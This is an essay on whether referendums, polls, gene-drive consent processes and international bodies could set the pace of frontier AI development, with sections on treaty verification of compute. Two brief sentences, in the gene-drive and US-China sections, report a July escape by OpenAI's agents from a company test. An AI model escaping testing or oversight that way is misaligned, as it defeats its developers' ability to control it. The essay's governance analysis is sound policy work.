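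Swiss citizens can propose changes to the federal constitution but not to ordinary federal laws. According to ch.ch's *Popular initiative*, an official guide, they must collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months, and the vote may come years later because the government and parliament deliberate first. An amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Campaigners for stricter neutrality started collecting signatures in November 2022 and submitted them in April 2024. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Volksabstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026) records that parliament took until March 2026 to reach its position.

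| Route | Example | First formal step | Vote | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss initiative | Stricter neutrality | November 2022 | September 2026 | Almost 4 years to the vote |
| California initiative | A law filed in December 2026 | December 2026 | November 2028 | 24 months to legal effect |
| California initiative, well timed | A law filed in October 2025 | October 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months to legal effect |
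| Vote called by California's legislature | Proposition 50 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 4 months to legal effect |

Even a well-timed initiative, at 14 months, is slow compared with AI progress. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of software tasks AI can manage would grow nearly tenfold in that time, and would roughly double in the four months that Proposition 50 took.

Opponents can get a law onto the ballot more quickly. In Switzerland they have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures. In California they have 90 days, and a successful petition suspends the law until the vote. Tobacco companies used this against a ban on flavoured tobacco that was due to start in January 2021. In November 2022, 63 per cent of voters upheld the ban, but by then the companies had gained almost two more years of sales.

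AI companies could do the same to the moratorium on self-improving AI that California legislators introduced in December 2026. If it became law in autumn 2027, a petition could suspend it until November 2028. Signature campaigns in 2024 cost an average of $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). At that price the petition would cost roughly $8 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The legislature could prevent this by passing the moratorium as an urgency statute, which is exempt from referendum, but that takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

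### What voters could have changed in 2026

Campaigners filed five AI initiatives for California's 2026 ballot, and one, by Alexander Oldham, would have given a public body direct power over the pace of AI development. It would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven expert members. Companies would have had to notify the commission before expanding the capabilities of their systems, and it could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances. It could also have issued emergency orders and fined a company up to 20 per cent of its Californian revenue, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). Executives who wilfully broke certain rules could have gone to prison for two to six years.

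The proposal sensibly gave voters the authorising decision and left the operating decisions to the commission. But the commission would also have set the capability threshold that decided which companies it regulated, so voters could not have known how widely the law would apply. The proposal never reached a vote because Oldham, who filed it on 1 December 2025, withdrew it on 26 February 2026, about three weeks after the state let him start collecting signatures.

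A ballot measure from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the mother of a former OpenAI employee might have indirectly affected the pace of AI development. It would have let a state board reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company, including conversions since January 2024. Applying it to OpenAI could have made it harder for the company to raise money for computing.

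The best-funded proposals did not address the pace of AI development. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed an initiative on chatbots and children in October 2025, and OpenAI filed a milder rival in December. On 9 January they merged the two into a proposal covering age checks, advertising, emotional manipulation and independent safety audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). Other online safety groups complained that it would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. By late November 2026, the California Secretary of State listed no petition in circulation to regulate AI companies. The closest petition proposed overhauling much of state government and giving students AI tutors.

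Swiss campaigners are collecting signatures for the Internet-Initiative (2026), a constitutional amendment on online platforms, search engines and services that generate content with AI. Providers would have to limit the manipulation of democratic decisions and protect people from cybercrime. That might affect which AI services a company offers in Switzerland, but it wouldn't slow the training of the underlying models. The signatures are due by 3 September 2027, and if the later stages took as long as they did for the neutrality initiative, the vote would come in early 2030. In the EU, a citizens' initiative with a million signatures obliges the European Commission to respond, but not to propose a law or hold a vote.

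### Voting on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters considered 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to the CNBC and Bloomberg reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, limits on electricity use, zoning changes for particular sites and advisory votes among the questions.

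These results are poor evidence that voters want slower AI development. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes them to anger over utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also points to local control.

The measures are also an imprecise way to slow development. A ban applies to a data centre whether it would have trained a frontier model or stored hospital records. The company can often build in another county or abroad. Large data centres usually take a year or more to build, so blocking a new one has no effect on models that companies are already training.

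A developer short of computing power can also choose what to cut. Suppose local bans meant that a company's compute grew threefold over two years instead of fourfold. If the company raised the share of compute it used for research from 60 to 80 per cent, it would have as much research compute as it had planned, and its customers would bear the whole shortage. Enough bans would probably slow every American developer eventually, but voters couldn't choose by how much, and the bans would restrict medical research as readily as self-improving AI.

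### What happened after votes on nuclear power

Several European countries have asked voters about nuclear power, which is also complex and potentially dangerous.

| Vote | What the ballot asked | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Should a law allowing the Zwentendorf plant to start take effect? | 50.5% no | 64% |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for ending nuclear power? | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | 76% |
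| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three rules that supported nuclear plants? | 72% to 81% yes | 65% |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Stop approving new plants for ten years? | 54.5% yes | 40% |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the rules allowing new nuclear generation? | 94% yes | 55% |

Austria's vote was the closest, and its result has lasted the longest. The government had already built the plant, and voters stopped it from opening by a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied his standing to the result, so some people probably voted against him rather than against nuclear power. Parliament banned nuclear generation within weeks anyway, and the ban is still in force.

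Sweden's ballot was the closest to a question about pace. The first two plans would have phased out nuclear power at whatever rate the need for electricity to support jobs and welfare allowed, while the third set a limit of about ten years. Voters could not choose to keep nuclear power indefinitely. The first two plans together won 58 per cent, so politicians could claim a mandate to end nuclear power and, almost as easily, a mandate to do so slowly. Parliament chose 2010 as the end date and dropped it in 1997. In 2010 it voted 174 to 172 to allow replacement reactors. Six of the twelve reactors in the original programme still run.

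In 1987 Italians voted on questions related to nuclear power, such as whether the national government could choose a site when local authorities could not agree, but not directly on whether the country should have nuclear power. The vote came 18 months after the Chernobyl accident. The government read it as a rejection of nuclear power and closed the remaining plants by 1990. A later government planned new plants, but voters stopped the plan in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. In 2025 the Italian cabinet approved another bill to bring nuclear power back.

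Swiss voters gave a detailed answer on nuclear power through a series of yes-or-no votes. On the day they accepted the ten-year moratorium, they rejected a separate proposal to phase out existing plants. In 2003, after the moratorium had expired, they refused to renew it. They banned new plants in 2017. *Referendum gegen neue AKWs in der Schweiz eingereicht* (2026) reports that when parliament later moved to allow new plants again, opponents collected more than 131,800 signatures, by their own count, to force another vote.

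Voters can therefore decide the future of a complex technology, at least for a decade or so, and they can approve a pause with an end date. Frontier AI is harder to control by referendum. Austrians could stop a power station because it was in Austria, but a Swiss vote against training frontier models would bind almost none of the companies that train them.

### What polls can and cannot tell a government

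Polls are much quicker than referendums, and they can show whether people prefer speed or safety. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults which of the two the government should prioritise. Eighty per cent wanted it to maintain rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64 per cent said that developers should wait to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

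The least specific position is the most popular. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but the question didn't mention any drawback. Support was lower in the Gallup question, which mentioned slower progress, and lower still for holding back superhuman AI. The polls had different samples and dates, so wording may not explain the whole difference. People also have conflicting wishes. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

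Pollsters have asked less about who should decide. Nearly three-quarters of Gallup's respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests, and 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Neither result shows whether respondents want Congress, an agency or voters to set the pace.

Opinion can also change once a campaign begins. In September 2012, a poll found 61 per cent of Californians in favour of labelling genetically modified food. Food and seed companies spent about $45 million opposing the labelling measure, and in November it won less than 49 per cent of the vote. Unlike a poll, a referendum lets every eligible voter take part and both sides campaign, and voters know that the result may bind them. Those who lose have not consented to the policy itself, but they have had a fair chance to defeat it, which gives them a better reason to accept it than a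 survey does.

### A mandate at a price

Most initiatives fail. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) found that only 19 per cent of the 2,152 initiatives submitted in California since 1911 had qualified for the ballot and that voters had passed 35 per cent of those, so about one in fifteen became law. Voters tell pollsters that measures are too complicated and that special interests have too much influence, and they tend to vote no when in doubt. Oregon has tried to help by asking small panels of randomly chosen voters to study some measures and write a page for the official voters' guide. A similar panel could at least explain to voters what a waiting period for AI models is.

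Campaign spending is a more serious problem. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent more than $200 million supporting Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating their drivers as employees, and it passed with 59 per cent of the vote. CalMatters (2026) contrasted that campaign with OpenAI's willingness to compromise over child safety. OpenAI might be less willing to compromise on a measure that could halt its training runs.

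Proposition 22 is also very hard to change, because amendments generally need a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature. Legislators can amend a voter-approved law without another public vote only if its text allows them to. Common Sense Media's original initiative would have let them do so by a simple majority, while OpenAI's rival initiative required two-thirds. An AI measure would therefore need to be easy to amend or leave any technical limit to an agency.

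Still, politicians find a referendum result hard to ignore. Austria's governing party wanted to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but parliament banned nuclear power within weeks of the party losing the referendum by one percentage point. Macron, by contrast, could dismiss the French climate convention's proposals as the work of 150 people.

California's legislature could put a measure on the ballot, as it did with Proposition 50, asking voters whether a state agency should have the power to impose waiting periods on frontier developers. The measure would cover most of the leading American companies, and the vote could take place within three months. Congress could still override the result, but overriding millions of voters is harder to defend than overriding a state legislature.

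## What do decisions on gene drives show about consent?

A vote in California on frontier AI would leave out nearly everyone a dangerous model could harm. Biologists have faced a similar problem for about a decade with gene drives, genetic changes that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit. A gene drive can spread through a wild population and across borders. Whoever releases one therefore makes a decision for many other people, who may be unable to reverse it.

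### How a gene drive spreads

An animal that carries a gene variant on one chromosome of a pair normally passes it to about half its offspring. If scientists put a harmless variant into 1 per cent of a large population's chromosomes, its share would stay at about 1 per cent.

The best-known kind of gene drive carries instructions for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. Nearly all the offspring then inherit it. A drive that starts on a share *p* of chromosomes would reach a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(2^*n*) after *n* generations if the copying never fails, animals mate at random and the drive doesn't harm its carriers. From 1 per cent, it would reach 72 per cent in seven generations and 99 per cent in nine.

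In 2018, scientists at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive aimed at female fertility had spread to every mosquito in their cages within 7 to 11 generations, after which the populations collapsed. A drive would spread more slowly in the wild because wild populations mix gradually and can evolve resistance. No one is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

Kevin Esvelt, now a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues published the idea of CRISPR gene drives in 2014 so that public discussion could start before anyone built one. A modelling paper he co-wrote in 2018 found that releasing even a few animals could spread a drive to most connected populations. Researchers could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would leave engineered DNA behind and might not repair any ecological damage.

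A villager can't individually refuse a gene drive in the local mosquitoes the way a patient can refuse a drug. Consent therefore has to mean permission from a group, and someone must decide which group to ask and how large a majority is enough.

### The 2018 compromise

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, was the obvious place for a worldwide rule on gene drives. Campaigners wanted a temporary ban on releases, but governments rejected it at a meeting in Egypt on 29 November 2018. According to a news report reposted by Genetic Literacy Project, the ban never had much chance because the convention works by consensus and countries friendly to biotechnology opposed it.

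The decision that governments did adopt, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, calls on them "to apply a precautionary approach". They should consider releasing gene drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a risk assessment of the particular case and with measures in place to limit harm. As a third condition, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected should be "sought or obtained" where appropriate.

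Those three words allow a government to ask a community for consent, be refused, and go ahead. The condition also depends on national circumstances and legislation, and the decision has no penalties. Both sides could accept the decision partly because it settled so little.

The 2018 text noted that specific guidance on assessing gene drives might be useful. Six years later, in 2024, governments adopted voluntary guidance, which the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed as a turning point in its *Outcome Statement* (2024). According to Third World Network, negotiators left a preparatory meeting in 2026 with major differences unresolved over synthetic biology (the redesign of living things, which includes gene drives). Governments adopted a decision on the subject that October, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway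 to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). They will next meet in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

The two-year gap between meetings has done little harm so far because no gene drive has been ready for release. Rules for particular AI models would have to be made more quickly.

### A moratorium that failed by one vote

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has more than 1,500 members, including states, government agencies, campaign groups and Indigenous organisations. Its decisions have no legal force, but governments often reuse its wording.

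The IUCN had been working on synthetic biology since a resolution in 2016. It held what it called a citizens' assembly, although the 15 participants represented member organisations and were not chosen by lot from the public. They took a training course, deliberated for a week and produced 80 recommendations, according to IUCN (2025). Drafters then went through two rounds of review and more than 800 comments.

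Members adopted the resulting policy with 88 per cent in favour at a congress in Abu Dhabi on 14 October 2025, according to *Innovation Wins* (2025) by Revive & Restore, a group that promotes biotechnology in conservation. The policy neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology. It calls for a separate decision on each use and for the free, prior and informed consent of affected communities.

The next day members voted on a moratorium. One version of the text, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems", including those with gene drives, until further conditions were met. Minderoo, an Australian member, objected that a moratorium would contradict the convention's 2018 decision, and so used a compromise meant to encourage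 caution to argue against a stricter rule. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) describes how members approved five amendments and then narrowly rejected the amended motion. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), which republished a campaign group's account, and NBC News' *Should scientists be allowed to edit the genes of wild animals* both put the margin at one vote.

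If roughly the same members voted on both days, at least 38 per cent of them supported both the policy and the moratorium. They evidently thought case-by-case scrutiny was compatible with a temporary ban, but the opposing camps treated the result as a choice between the two. Supporters of the moratorium complained that a few well-funded developers had shaped the agenda, and Indigenous-led groups objected that rules on consultation should have come first, as Buffalo's Fire's *IUCN supports synthetic biology despite Indigenous opposition* (2025) reported.

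Nine years of consultation produced an IUCN policy that most members could accept, but they remained almost evenly split on whether to wait. An international vote on pausing AI could easily be just as close, and the losing side would have little reason to accept a result decided by one vote.

### Permission given and withdrawn in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research project led by Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, hopes eventually to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. As a first step, in 2019 it released several thousand sterile modified males in the village of Bana, in Burkina Faso. The planned second step was to release males modified to father almost only sons. Neither kind carried a gene drive, so the modification would die out or fade from the wild population. Any release of mosquitoes with a gene drive would come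 later.

In July 2025, Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies and a health research ethics committee approved the project's second step, a release of male mosquitoes, and the villages at the field sites agreed to it, according to Target Malaria (2025). On 11 August, the team released about 16,000 of them in the village of Souroukoudingan.

A week later, the authorities sealed the buildings that held the modified mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had halted all the project's activities and would destroy the remaining samples. The ministry itself described the released males as having no gene drive, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that the halt followed a disinformation campaign and a raid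 on the project's facilities, and that the government cited a lack of public support.

It is unclear whether the public had withdrawn its consent. A coalition of local groups had strongly criticised the release, and a village cannot properly consent for a whole country. But the military government had taken power in a coup and held no vote on the project. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) called Target Malaria the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's rulers, who may have objected to foreign influence as much as to the mosquitoes.

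The halt shows how much a state can do within its own territory. Burkina Faso was able to end a programme begun in 2012 within 11 days of the release because the mosquitoes and the staff were in the country. It could not have stopped any of its six neighbours from releasing a gene drive that later crossed the border.

### Asking the islanders first

Esvelt has tried to involve the public much earlier. In 2016 he brought a proposal to Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts where Lyme disease is common. Ticks often pick up Lyme bacteria by biting white-footed mice. His project, Mice Against Ticks, would release mice that are born with protective antibodies and pass them on to their young, so that fewer ticks would become infected.

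Kevin Esvelt had no mice to release when he first asked residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard about the project. He opened his laboratory's notebooks, grant applications and finances to the public. In the Hertz Foundation's *Genetically engineered mice could fight Lyme disease off Cape Cod*, he said that nobody had the right to "tinker behind closed doors" with systems that affect many people. CAI's *Mice Against Ticks gathers more feedback* (2018) reported that his team went back for regular meetings with residents on both islands.

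Joanna Buchthal, Esvelt and colleagues wrote in a 2019 paper on the project that talking to residents had led them to use only white-footed mouse DNA if possible. That ruled out a gene drive, because CRISPR's parts come from bacteria. The team would instead have to release enough mice for the protection to spread by ordinary inheritance. The islanders got a method that is slower and probably more expensive, but easier to confine.

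A release would still need approval from local, state and federal regulators and support from residents on both islands, according to MIT Media Lab's *In an effort to curb Lyme disease, scientists hope to release thousands*. In June 2026, ten years after the first meetings, Fox News' *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* described the project as still doing research.

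Scientists had little experience of editing white-footed mice, and the pandemic interrupted the work, so the meetings shouldn't be blamed for most of that time. The residents may have been unusually easy to consult, because they live on islands with a known disease problem and Esvelt could put the plan to many of them in person.

### Two votes in the Florida Keys

Officials in the Florida Keys put a related question on the ballot. The British company Oxitec wanted to test modified male mosquitoes whose offspring would die before adulthood, to reduce a species that spreads dengue and Zika. Unlike a gene drive, the modification would disappear unless the company kept releasing mosquitoes. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the trial in August 2016, and the local mosquito control district had chosen the suburb of Key Haven as the site.

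On 8 November 2016, voters in Key Haven and the surrounding county answered separate advisory questions on whether they favoured a local trial using genetically modified mosquitoes against a disease-carrying species. About 58 per cent of county voters supported a trial in the county, while about 65 per cent of Key Haven voters opposed one in Key Haven.

The district's board followed both results by dropping Key Haven and approving a trial elsewhere in the county. This sensibly respected a local refusal, but people who had approved a trial in general might now find it on their own street. By the time the board gave its final approval in August 2020, Oxitec had switched to a newer strain and the Environmental Protection Agency had taken over the federal review. The board did not hold another public vote. The first mosquitoes emerged in spring 2021.

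The result depended on which electorate officials counted, because Key Haven voted against the trial while the county as a whole voted for it. Officials could satisfy both electorates by moving the trial. A government could likewise move a data centre, but moving a frontier model's training to another town would not reduce the risk to the town that refused it.

### What early involvement achieved and cost

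| Process | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUCN policy on synthetic biology | 2016 | Adopted in October 2025 | About 9 years |
| Target Malaria in Burkina Faso | 2012 | Two releases without a gene drive, then a halt in August 2025 | About 13 years |
| Mice Against Ticks | 2016 | No release by June 2026 | 10 years so far |
| Florida Keys trial | 2016 votes | First release in spring 2021 | About 4½ years |

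Public involvement had its clearest effect in Massachusetts, where residents spoke before the researchers had committed to a design. In Florida the company and the regulators had already chosen the technology, and voters could affect only the location. In Burkina Faso the villages' agreement did not protect the project from a national campaign against it.

Delay is easier to defend for Lyme disease, which rarely kills, than for malaria. The Ghanaian Times' *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress sets new course* reports that Yacine Djibo, who runs the health organisation Speak Up Africa, welcomed the IUCN's rejection of a moratorium and said that malaria kills a child in Africa nearly every minute. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* puts malaria deaths in Burkina Faso alone at close to 30,000 a year, though more recent World Health Organization estimates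 are nearer 16,000.

Those figures overstate the deaths that a year's delay would cause, because the males released in August 2025 were never going to prevent much malaria and a gene drive might not work. If a gene drive had a one-in-five chance of working and would then halve the country's malaria deaths, each year of delay would cause about 1,600 deaths on average, using the lower estimate. That is still a lot of deaths to accept for a consultation. Nearly all of the harm would fall on people in Burkina Faso, while many of the campaigners for a moratorium live in countries without malaria.

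Going faster also has risks. If an early release went wrong, or people believed it had, governments across Africa might refuse gene drives for decades. Target Malaria lost its programme in Burkina Faso after more than ten years of careful work, and a project with fewer permissions would have been easier to shut down. But the case also weakens the common promise that developers who patiently consult the public will eventually be allowed to proceed.

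A fair process would need to include the views of people whom a delay would harm, as a pause in AI would harm patients. The IUCN's members at least included organisations from countries with a lot of malaria.

### How far the comparison goes

Gene drive research is much easier to hold back than frontier AI. A few laboratories do it, mostly with money from foundations and governments, and none would lose customers by waiting another year. The number of companies building frontier models is also small, but their investors and competitors make waiting expensive.

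A field trial also happens at a known place on a known date. Regulators can examine one kind of mosquito, and villagers can discuss it before its release. An AI company improves its models almost continuously, often without telling people which version they are using. A community would struggle to give informed consent to a model that might change while they were still discussing it.

Gene drives and AI may differ most in when the danger starts. Gene drive researchers work behind several barriers, such as sealed cages and locations where an escaped insect could not survive. The public can reasonably leave that work to specialists and decide only on the first release. AI can be dangerous before release, as OpenAI's July break-ins showed, so permission would have to cover some training and internal use.

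Asking for that permission for every model would be impractical. A legislature could instead require wider agreement for the steps that are hardest to reverse. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot get the copies back, so publication is the closest thing in AI to releasing a gene drive. An American rule of this kind would not cover many of the models it was meant for, because the best models with published weights are Chinese.

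## Could an international body set a common speed?

A national limit on frontier AI binds only developers within the country's reach, so it can last only as long as the country's lead over its rivals. An international agreement could provide years, and possibly decades, of extra time, according to the AI Futures Project. A common limit would also make planning easier, because a government that slows only its own companies has to guess how fast everyone else will go.

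No international body has the power to set such a limit. Those that exist study AI, discuss it or write principles for it.

### Bodies that inform and bodies that write principles

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All UN members can take part in the dialogue, which is planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts summarise research for governments but may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their remit. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could help countries that have no testing institute of their own, but it has no right to examine an unreleased model.

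The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty needed five ratifications to take effect. It requires governments to keep uses of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it largely leaves out the training of new models.

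Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a political agreement called the Manchester Compact, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. But the G20 works by consensus, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US has already asked the group not to govern AI. A text that Washington could accept would probably contain little about speed.

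### An agency that certifies national regulators

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. National regulators would do the daily work. A company would have to notify its government before a frontier training run and submit a risk assessment, and might later need approval to start. The agency would check that each country's rules met a common standard and that its regulator enforced them.

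Belfield would build the agency gradually out of the existing network of government AI testing institutes. The institutes would run joint evaluations, agree on safeguards, begin monitoring compliance and eventually try out data centre inspections. Countries whose regulation the agency had not certified would not be allowed to import advanced chips. A registry would list each chip under a unique ID, and inspectors would make random checks that chips were where their owners claimed.

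The common standard could include a waiting period, for example. The agency would check that every national regulator imposed it, and would not have to choose a speed for the world each month.

Few companies can make the chips, which gives the threat some force. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59. But the threat has less force against China now, because the US already withholds its best chips from Chinese buyers however well Beijing regulates AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain. He also thought China was many years behind, so better chips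 would probably still tempt Beijing, but Washington would have to reverse its policy to offer them.

Belfield expected building these institutions to take years or decades. The proposal depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model, control over chips would matter less.

### A halt, and the means to order one

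*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes a halt from an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI could escape control should want an off switch, since the monitoring it involves would also help against terrorists. The halt would be a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers had good reason to believe that work could resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades. They accept that a halt would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

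Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The US and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of what Belfield says OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The institute concedes that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

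A ceiling that low leaves some margin for training methods that get more capability from the same compute. But it would affect many more organisations than a waiting period for frontier companies would, creating more opponents and more work for inspectors.

### The US-China plan

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040*, a reader's post, sets out the steps. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while they negotiate. Training then resumes, but every frontier company must publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. The companies keep the weights secret because a covert project could build on them and terrorists could remove the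 models' safeguards.

Under the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what it was doing, without a global regulator.

The paper argues for this over an open-ended halt partly because any treaty will probably end eventually, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years. A country could then race ahead with the computing power it had built up in the meantime. To prevent that, China would put its new data centres in Canada and the US would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its machines there rather than let the other have them.

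This is the hardest part of the plan to believe. In a crisis, either government might seize the other's machines early for fear that the other would strike first. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious danger and verification and destruction both work reliably.

Others doubt that the two governments would agree at all. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

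*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, objects that the plan lacks real decision procedures: if one country dislikes another's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". If the talks failed, the research would presumably continue, so the less cautious government would set the speed. A stricter default, under which disputed work stopped until both sides approved it, would give that power to the more cautious government. Either default could work, but the treaty has to specify one.

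### What would each side have to verify?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, points out that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh explains that with AI, a government would worry that its rival had hidden some chips or was using declared chips for forbidden training. It might also worry about better algorithms.

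| What a rival might hide | What a government could do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Look for its heat and electricity use | A registry that both sides accept |
| Small groups of chips | Compare sales and ownership records | Tracking from the factory, including for Chinese chips |
| Training on declared chips | Insist that the owner switch them off | Proven equipment that permits only approved uses |
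| Better algorithms | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | A physical trace to look for |

According to the interview, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent could still matter. Suppose the world had 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. A country that gathered 1 per cent of them, or 200,000, in one place and ran them at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. But those chips would draw roughly 300 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite that detects heat. Scattering them would hide them better but slow the training.

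Checking what declared chips are doing is harder, because the same machines train models and serve customers. Marsh wants the US government to pay to develop equipment that would let a data centre run models from an approved list but not train new ones. A few thousand vetted installers and auditors would fit and inspect it. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor does not learn what that work is.

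Without such preparation, the AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Countries may therefore be able to verify a crude halt today, but with enormous disruption for everyone who uses AI. They can't yet verify a common speed limit that lets companies keep serving customers. Marsh warns that delay makes the problem worse, since each year there are more chips to find and China makes more of its own.

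Algorithms are the biggest gap, since researchers can improve a method without using much electricity. Requiring companies to publish all their research would help only if inspectors could tell when something was missing. To do that, inspectors would probably need to work inside the leading companies, some of which also serve their country's armed forces.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

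The two governments talked about AI several times during the year, but neither publicly mentioned limiting how fast it is developed. After a summit in Beijing in May, Trump said he and Xi had talked about "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

In September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials for AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A few days later, Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington and urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). On 26 September, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue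 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Stan noted that the White House did not define an incident. So it is unclear whether either government would have to report something like the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which began inside a company's test. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, ruled out anything more ambitious, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

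By November, Bessent was describing plans to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

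Those limits could help or hurt the chances of a deal. Marsh argues that a stronger American position gives China more reason to negotiate but may give the US less. The talks could also fail for more ordinary reasons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the US sent technical experts to a May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

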